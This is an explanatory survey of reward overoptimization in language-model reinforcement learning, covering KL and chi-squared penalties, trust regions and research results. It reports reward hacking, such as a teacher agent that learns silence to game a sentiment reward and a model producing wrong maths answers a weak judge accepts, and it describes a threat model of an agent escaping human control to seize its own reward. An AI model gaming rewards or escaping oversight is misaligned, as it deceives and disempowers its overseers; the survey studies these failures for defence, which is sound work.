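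The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning finds high scores by sampling. A text with probability 10⁻¹² appears about once in a trillion answers, so training would rarely sample it unless higher-scoring intermediate texts led toward it. The heavy-tailed theorem also does not apply when the reward is bounded. In this example, capping the score at 10 would reduce the gain from 1,000 to 0.01.

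Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

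Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling gold scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent, so that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad. They didn't search the whole space of texts, and future reward sources may have heavier tails. But if current reward models are light-tailed and still produce overoptimization, a KL penalty can fail even when no output gets an extreme score.

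### Chi-squared penalties

One reply is to keep the penalty but base it on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a short argument for why this suits reward errors. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors on the reference model's outputs. The proxy gain and the true gain then differ by

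Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x) − 1) · (error(x) − mean error) ≤ s · √χ²

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and some pattern of errors always makes it exact. For the garbled texts, s is 10⁶ · √(10⁻¹²) = 1 and √χ² is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000, which equals the worthless gain. A chi-squared limit would have flagged this move, even though its KL divergence was only 0.02 nats. However, the bound requires knowing s, and a sample from the reference model would almost certainly contain no garbled text, so s would appear to be zero.

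*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which has an implicit KL penalty, and adds a chi-squared penalty by replacing ln(P/Q) in the objective with P/Q + ln(P/Q). For rewards between 0 and R, the KL optimum can make an output at most about exp(R/β) times as likely as before, while the new optimum can make it only about 1 + R/β times as likely, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11.

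Their main example has four possible answers and n labeled pairs. With n = 100, the reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5 percent of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and otherwise gives a common worthless answer. There is a 13 percent chance that no rare answer appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap the values of the two. At β = 0.1, Huang and colleagues' formulas give these results:

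| Model | Probability of the overrated answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalty | 3% | 0.47 |

The KL-penalized model ends up worse than the reference model. Raising β helps, but even the best β reaches only about 0.42. Huang and colleagues show that the gap between the methods matters more with more data, because the KL method approaches the safe answer's value exponentially more slowly.

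They also prove more generally that, with n labeled pairs, the new method's true reward falls short of any comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the comparison model's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The proof assumes that the language model can represent the optimum and that rewards are bounded, and the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know in advance. The cap on ratios also applies to good answers. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million times, a factor of 11 raises that to only 11 in a million.

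Bakshi and Bose's planner for simulated robots samples many possible movements around those of a policy copied from demonstrations, then weights them by exp(score/λ), the same rule as P* with λ in place of β. Searching harder, with a lower λ, reduced the true return by up to 76 percent. In one task, the copied policy opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs. With a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons, the harder search opened it in none of 20, even though the comparisons matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs that the labeler could decide.

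A chi-squared rule kept 86 to 94 percent of the copied policy's return in that task and another. Bakshi and Bose set its strength using 100 pairs of movements ranked by their true return. In real use, a person would have to judge those rankings. The rule was the safest method they tried, but it gained little where search was useful. It also can't detect an error that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

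### Divergence over visited states

In tasks with many steps, a penalty on differences in actions can be small even when those actions lead to very different states. Suppose a driving policy always takes a turn that the reference policy takes one time in a thousand. The divergence at that step is 6.9 nats, but averaged over a journey of 1,000 steps it is 0.007 nats per step, and the car may spend the rest of the journey on the wrong road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions.

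The paper assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a known positive correlation over the states the reference policy visits, and proves that the penalized objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In the experiments, penalties on visited states led to higher true reward in every environment. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some environments because they either allowed reward hacking or prevented much improvement. The method must also train a discriminator network to estimate the divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring visited states doesn't by itself fix the weakness of KL divergence when errors are heavy-tailed, which is a reason to change both the divergence and what it compares.

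Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the guarantee more exact. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy, and train for the worst of them. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let g be the gain in proxy reward. If the trained policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, then

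true gain ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8 and a proxy gain of g = 1, a chi-squared divergence of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.24, so the true reward could drop despite the same proxy gain. Across five environments, Liu and colleagues obtained higher worst-case returns than the method in *Correlated Proxies*. Their guarantee still depends on a correlation that developers must estimate without seeing the true reward. It also doesn't cover states that the reference policy never visits, where the proxy could be arbitrarily wrong.

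### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Other work from 2026 suggests that the path training takes matters as well as its optimum. A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current model partway through training. If the first round reaches its optimum, the new reference is proportional to Q · exp(r/β), and a second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the optimum is proportional to Q · exp(k · r/β), which is also the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/k. In theory, resets should therefore have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

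*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a separate gold reward model as the judge. The table gives the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary.

| Language model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
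| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. For Pythia 1B, the researchers also tried a range of weaker penalties, and none worked as well as the resets. In their explanation, the gradient (how steeply the reward changes as training adjusts the weights) shrank late in each round, and the proxy reward became more accurate on the model's current outputs. Each new round could then start from a region where the scores were more reliable.

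Ackermann and colleagues next replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. On general instructions, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained with the gradient penalty won 59.2 percent of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. All of these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty improved on early stopping alone, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The KL penalty helped even more when a weak language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularization, the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent as it learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy rose to 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and to 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty.

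He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images that the proxy reward model rates most highly relative to two other reward models. They also update the reference model periodically. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking and slowed learning less than penalizing every image did. The method depends on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's mistakes.

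How well the gradient penalty works depends on the shape of the reward model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues argue that mistaken scores often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the output causes a large change in reward. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption holds exactly for text. If a reward model overrates a broad region of outputs by a similar amount, the gradient there can be small, and the penalty could steer training into that region. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this in their experiments.

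## A KL budget that let a language model fall silent

A closeness constraint can fail because of errors in the reference model as well as in the reward. Developers keep a chatbot close to a reference because they want it to act like the people whose text the reference learned from. But the reference only predicts their behavior, and it gives some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that reinforcement learning can steer a model toward such behavior while staying within a KL budget. They support this with a small experiment and a theorem about ideal predictors.

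### A teacher rewarded for cheerful replies

In the experiment, a teacher talked with a student. Mixtral, an open language model without chat training, wrote the student's lines. An agent wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for each token. Whenever the student finished a reply, a sentiment model rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and training maximized the sum of the rewards.

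Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per nat. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning much. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining budget to use, and software blended its probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. The limit rose gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

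With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn up to twice as much but used more of the conversation's 256 tokens. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens and a spoken one 40, for example, silence would earn 16 points per conversation and speech at most 6. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. Ten nats was too small a budget for it to change the spacing or reliably get empty replies from the student, but it still used almost all of that budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

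GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two models named.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The smaller budget limited the damage, since the 10-nat agent usually beat the 20-nat one, but both were clearly worse than the model they started from. The reward could never exceed 1 per reply, so the heavy-tailed errors described in the previous section did not contribute to this.

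Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs, three with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The results therefore show what happens when training succeeds in exploiting the reward, but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. The margins of error, at most about 5 percentage points, account for the choice of transcripts but not for differences between runs. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge by later standards, but few people would prefer a teacher who responds to "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

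### The one-time cost of a simple pattern

The agent used much of the KL budget in the first few turns. Language models predict that a pattern in a text will continue, so after several silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent therefore needed the budget only to establish the pattern.

Suppose that the reference model assigns silence a probability of 1 percent on the first turn, 10 percent on the second, 50 percent on the third and 98 percent from then on. Staying silent for 30 turns uses 4.6 + 2.3 + 0.7 nats for the first three turns and 0.5 nats for the other 27, or 8.1 nats in all. Another 30 turns use only 0.6 nats more. If silence had a probability of 1 percent on every turn, 30 turns would use 138 nats, and a budget of 20 nats would allow only four. A total budget therefore limits behavior that stays improbable under the reference model much more than behavior that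 soon becomes probable.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but it produced a larger share of empty turns. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

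Useful changes can be just as concentrated. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined two models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, one model showed almost no divergence from the base model at more than 83 percent of token positions, and the other at more than 98 percent. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that most of the divergence from safety training in Llama and Gemma chat models was in the first few tokens. A monitor that tracks only where divergence occurs therefore can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

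### Close to the reference but far from the people

The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each within 10 kilometers of a third can be at most 20 kilometers apart. Cohen and colleagues show this with two coins. In their example, the trusted coin never lands heads and the reference coin lands heads 1 percent of the time, so the trusted coin's divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the reference coin has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted coin.

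Pretraining keeps the divergence of human text from the reference model small, and a KL budget does the same for the agent's divergence from the reference model, but neither limits the agent's divergence from people. Suppose that people do something with probability one in a billion, while the reference model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence of human text from the reference model. An agent that always does it has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model and 20.7 nats from people.

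Cohen and colleagues think the silent teacher is a case of this. If an agent within 10 nats of the reference model always shows some behavior, the reference model must give that behavior a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing to such remarks. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers but within 10 nats of Mixtral.

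The calculation is less secure than it looks, because the 10-nat agent wasn't always silent. If it followed the silent pattern in half of its conversations, the two-outcome inequality would put the pattern's minimum probability under Mixtral at only about one in 2 billion. For an agent that is always silent at 20 nats, the minimum is one in 485 million. Nobody counted silent conversations in the training data, which may also include blank forms and damaged transcripts, where empty lines are normal. The gap between Mixtral and real teachers is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

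### What a careful predictor can't rule out

The theorem explains why better prediction might not close this gap. It concerns a Bayesian predictor, which assigns weights to many hypotheses about how people act and predicts with their weighted average. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized version, the hypotheses are all possible prediction programs, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight.

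Take any program that predicts people well, and add an instruction to it: once event E has happened, choose actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. As long as E hasn't happened, the original and the altered program make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The same alteration works for every program, so when E first occurs, altered programs hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For any sequence of actions after E, it follows that

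reference probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) · probability under the reward-seeking policy

Taking logarithms gives a divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats between the reward-seeking policy and the reference. As with silence, the agent uses this part of the KL budget only once, however long it acts afterwards.

In Theorem 1, Δ is the sum of four program lengths. Three are for describing the event, the reward, and how much reward to aim for, and the fourth is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The target can be arbitrarily close to the highest reward, though a closer target may take longer to describe. The agent can also imitate the reference model without using any of its KL budget until something simple and unprecedented happens, then use the whole budget at once.

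More training data helps very little, because it only removes events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses dates as events. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so an easily described date always lies ahead. That date may come long after the agent has stopped running, so the result matters less for a short-lived agent. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

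The theorem is about reward, and it implies a safety risk only if the best available policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the highest reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If the best policy were harmless, the theorem would describe a way to get good behavior with a small KL budget.

### How much depends on Solomonoff induction

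One bit is 0.69 nats, so the experiment's budget of 20 nats allows a program of at most 28 bits, less than four characters of text. Code for a search procedure and a description of the reward would normally need far more. The theorem therefore guarantees an exploit only for much larger budgets, unless the programming language makes these instructions very short. The theorem's budget also covers divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the experiment renewed the budget with each conversation.

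The choice of programming language is a known difficulty for the whole theory. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that a sequence's complexity can differ by any amount between two languages. Solomonoff's predictions are also uncomputable, and any computable substitute loses the guarantee of eventually learning every computable pattern. Researchers also disagree about whether the theory describes real systems. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that it does, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that it does not.

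The core of the argument does not depend on program lengths. Sterkenburg traces the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor to a property called dominance, which means that for each of its hypotheses, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the same property. Any Bayesian predictor that gives some prior probability to the hypothesis "people act normally until E, then do something else" must give some probability to the something else, and program length only determines how much. The theorem does not apply to a predictor that gives such hypotheses no prior probability, but that predictor will adapt badly if people do change.

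The experiment provides some evidence on whether trained networks hedge in this way. It showed that an agent can redirect Mixtral to a simple, unhelpful pattern with a small one-time increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test their claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they can be described as "maximize this reward"; silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also didn't involve waiting for an unprecedented event. It used one base model and one opening transcript, so it is better evidence that this failure can happen than that it is common.

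### Total variation with a perfect reference

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that the reward-maximizing agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of trusted behavior. Total variation distance counts each unit of moved probability equally, wherever it goes, so the agent gains most by moving as much as the limit allows to the highest-scoring action.

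Suppose the trusted policy chooses A 90 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C never, and the flawed reward scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the agent moves 10 percentage points from A to C. With any finite KL budget, C would stay at zero and the agent would favor B. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider KL divergence the safer choice. The advantage is less clear for language models. They give every allowed text some probability, so a large KL budget can allow more of a rare behavior than a small total variation limit does.

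### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL budget and changing the reference. Their design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose. Suppose it keeps two hypotheses, one in which the teacher stays silent 5 percent of the time and one in which the teacher always replies. The imitator then replies 95 percent of the time, asks for help 5 percent of the time and never chooses silence itself.

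If the kept hypotheses include the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so an agent kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrators. This bound holds even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The true hypothesis stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its initial weight. The guarantee requires that the true hypothesis was among the initial hypotheses and that developers can estimate its initial weight.

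The imitator asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. In a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. About 12,000 of those steps called for a choice, so it asked in roughly 4 percent of them. The theorem's limit for this problem, assuming equal initial weights, is around 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to be useful in practice.

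Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it as a reference. They suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a method of this kind that can be run. It picks one of k models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. With s = 1, any model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. But if Cohen and colleagues are right about hedging, each language model already behaves like an average over many hypotheses, and all the models may leave some probability on the same simple behavior. Taking the minimum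 over these averages removes less than taking it over the hypotheses themselves.

The cautious reference also restricts good behavior. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people might happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps were things no person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits superhuman performance. Another reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well. This could be useful if summaries had their own, smaller budget. If one in 22,000 of the reference model's conversations fits the summary "the teacher says nothing", a limit of 1 nat on summaries would keep the share of the agent's conversations that fit it below 15 percent, even with 10 nats available for the wording.

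A more recent proposal drops the closeness constraint. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its predictor gives some probability to a large loss, −L. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the predictor still gives some probability to the loss following, so the expected reward falls and a trusted mentor takes over. The leftover probability that a reward-seeking agent could exploit under a KL budget makes this agent cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing never causes a sufficiently simple event to happen for the first time, and that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. Their bound on how far the agent falls short of that mentor while it learns grows with L, so greater caution can mean slower learning. These results assume an ideal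 predictor, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't tested the agent experimentally.

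## Trust regions in reinforcement learning of language models

A trust region keeps each update close to the version of the model that generated the training answers, so that the estimated gain in reward stays accurate. Training software usually collects a large batch of answers and uses it for several updates, so after the first update the answers come from a slightly outdated model. The software corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but it does not correct for the change in the probability of the text before that token. The resulting error grows as the two versions diverge.

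### The TRPO bound

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a method from 2015, comes with a guarantee about this estimate, which Qi and colleagues adapt to language models. Let T be the length of an answer in tokens, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two versions' next-token probabilities after any partial text. For rewards between 0 and 1,

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2T(T − 1) · ε²

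Any update whose estimated gain exceeds the penalty must raise the average reward.

The penalty grows roughly with the square of the length because a change early in an answer affects everything after it. By token t, the total variation distance between the two versions' texts so far can be as large as (t − 1) · ε. The estimate ignores this difference, which adds an error of at most 4ε · (t − 1)ε at that token. Summing these errors over all T tokens gives the formula. With ε = 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 for an answer of 100 tokens but 2 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is more than any possible gain.

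Reasoning models write much longer answers than that. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a penalty of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens when the KL divergence at each token is at most 0.0001 nats. Their tightest bound gives a penalty of 4.1 if the total variation distance is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole answer. No true gain can exceed 1, so this bound could guarantee an improvement only if the estimated gain were more than four times that maximum, although the paper calls the bound non-vacuous. Dividing both distances by ten would reduce the penalty to 0.04.

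Even a tight bound applies only to the reward that training maximizes. If that reward is a flawed proxy for answer quality, an update can satisfy the bound and still make the answers worse.

### PPO clipping and GRPO

TRPO's calculations are too expensive for large models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaces them with a rule that looks only at the tokens in the sampled answers. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

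min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

where "clip" moves r to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With a typical c of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20 percent earns nothing further, and neither does cutting the probability of a token in a bad answer by more than 20 percent. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further. It doesn't pull a token back, and since all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can still push its ratio out of the range.

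Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, keeps the clipping but computes the advantage more simply. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Many versions then divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The usual GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty to a fixed reference model, which is separate from the clipping.

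### What the ratio measures

The total variation distance at a given position is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old version. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the one token that was actually sampled. Qi and colleagues show that this check can be misleading. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although its probability has changed by less than 0.01. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, so PPO does not clip it, although its probability has changed by 0.19, about 19 times as much.

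The probability ratio is the wrong measure for TRPO's purpose, because the error in the estimated gain depends on how much probability moves. It is better suited to limiting rare harms, since a cap on the ratio would prevent a behavior from becoming 100 times as common by rising from 0.0001 to 0.01. Qi and colleagues found that PPO mostly clips tokens with probabilities below about 0.15, and that lifting the limit for tokens below 0.1 made training more efficient. Developers who want faster learning therefore have a reason to loosen the limit on low-probability tokens, where it would do the most to prevent rare behaviors from becoming common.

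### Divergence masks, position and whole answers

Qi and colleagues replace clipping with a mask that drops a token from an update if the old and new versions of the model already differ too much at that position and the update would move them further apart. An approximation that takes little compute compares only the sampled token's old and new probabilities, using their difference instead of their ratio.

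They tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Training without a trust region collapsed even with very small updates, while training with the mask reached nearly perfect scores. Most of the damage came from updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a bad answer. These made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates, and blocking only them prevented the collapse.

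Training stability also depended on which probabilities served as the reference. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical weights. When Qi and colleagues measured distance from the old probabilities as computed by the training software, training collapsed despite the mask. It stayed stable when they instead used the probabilities the generation software had computed while producing the answers.

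A mask on total variation distance does little to restrain rare tokens. With a threshold of 0.15, a token with a probability of one in a million could reach 15 percent before the mask applied, whereas PPO would remove the incentive to raise it further at 1.2 in a million. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also constrain rare tokens loosely, and do so deliberately. They replace the mask with a smooth penalty that weakens an update as it nears the threshold and reverses it beyond. They reject an earlier smooth method, which in effect used a chi-squared penalty, because its corrections can grow without limit for rare tokens. This property makes the chi-squared divergence attractive against reward errors, but it is a source of instability here. Yao and colleagues report more stable and efficient training with their penalty across several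 model sizes.

Li and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the old and new versions of a model, averaged over the old version's outputs. They drop a whole answer from training if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large, arguing that one such token makes the rest of the answer unreliable evidence. In their tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, PPO clipping made training less stable, while a limit of 0.05 nats on the worst token or 0.001 nats on the average token kept it stable. Limits twice as loose kept it stable only when used together. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, dropping an answer doesn't bring the two versions closer. Their guarantee holds only if the divergence stays within the limit after every partial text the models could produce, and the share of answers that pass is only a test of whether it does. The rule also rejects long answers more often, because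 they have more tokens that can fail.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit on divergence depend on a token's position. The limit is strictest at the start of an answer, since early changes affect more of the text, and rises by a quarter towards the end. A second limit applies to the average divergence so far, so a model that has already drifted within an answer can diverge less on the next token. The table shows the average percentage of problems that Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters solved on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

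| Method | 1.7B, already post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Divergence mask (Qi and colleagues) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Whole answers, worst token (Li and colleagues) | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Whole answers, average token (Li and colleagues) | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| Position and running average (Mao and colleagues) | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

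Another method, which limits the weight of large ratios but never blocks an update, collapsed on the largest model. Scores fell when Mao and colleagues randomly shuffled the position-dependent thresholds within each answer, so the order of the thresholds helps. The table reports each method's best score during training, which favors methods with lucky peaks, and the gaps on the smallest models are only a few points. The worst-token rule performed weakly on the largest model, though it was stable in Li and colleagues' own test.

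These comparisons measured stability, reward and accuracy, mostly in mathematics, but not changes in meaning. Qi and colleagues also trained a chat model on human preference data, and its answers won 80 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions. A win rate measures how often a judge preferred the new answers, but not how they differ from those the model would have given before training.

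### Accumulation over updates

Suppose that training repeatedly penalizes a token and each update cuts its probability by 20 percent, the most that clipping is meant to permit. After ten updates, its probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.99 · 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The model has gone from almost always choosing the token to rarely choosing it, even though each update stays within the limit. Similarly, 72 updates that each raise a token's probability by 20 percent can take it from one in a million to about one half, and training runs often have hundreds of updates.

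A limit on each step therefore doesn't limit how far the model moves over training. That also requires a limit measured from a fixed reference. In the example, the model ends 3.8 nats from its starting point at that position. A hard limit of 1 nat from the starting point would have stopped the fall at about 64 percent, during the second update. Resetting the reference model partway through training removes this protection. Repeated small rewrites of a text can add up in much the same way.

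The total divergence after several steps depends on their directions. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce 100 times the divergence of one step, while ten in unrelated directions produce about ten times as much. A reward that consistently favors the same change keeps the steps pointing in a similar direction, so the effects of flaws in the reward can accumulate as fast as real improvements.

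### Training without a fixed reference

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the KL penalty to a fixed reference model, as do the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that clipping alone still limits the KL divergence of each small update to an amount proportional to the square of the clipping width. This limit, too, applies to individual updates, not to the total change over training.

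*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the KL penalty when training language models to reason before translating. A comparison of three runs with β = 0.01 and three with no penalty found that the penalty kept answers shorter but made little difference to translation quality. Without the penalty, the models also gradually switched from reasoning in English to reasoning in the target language, although they weren't rewarded for doing so. The experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the switch.

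Feng and colleagues' results also show how the choice of reward affected meaning. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same clipping and no penalty. One reward was BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, and another was COMETKiwi, a metric trained on human judgments of quality. The table gives scores for Chinese-to-English translation, including XCOMET, a learned metric that neither version was trained on.

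| Model | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 85.0 |
| Trained on BLEU | 23.6 | 82.1 |
| Trained on COMETKiwi | 16.6 | 86.1 |

The version trained on BLEU matched the wording of human translations better but, judging by XCOMET, conveyed the meaning less well. Under the same limit on each step, translations came to convey meaning better or worse depending on the reward. XCOMET is itself an imperfect model, and the changes are modest, so this is mild evidence of semantic drift.

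### Why models trained on their own answers stay closer

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from another source. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 25 percent of the time. The closest model that is always correct drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. If supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to always give one correct wording that the base model would produce once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

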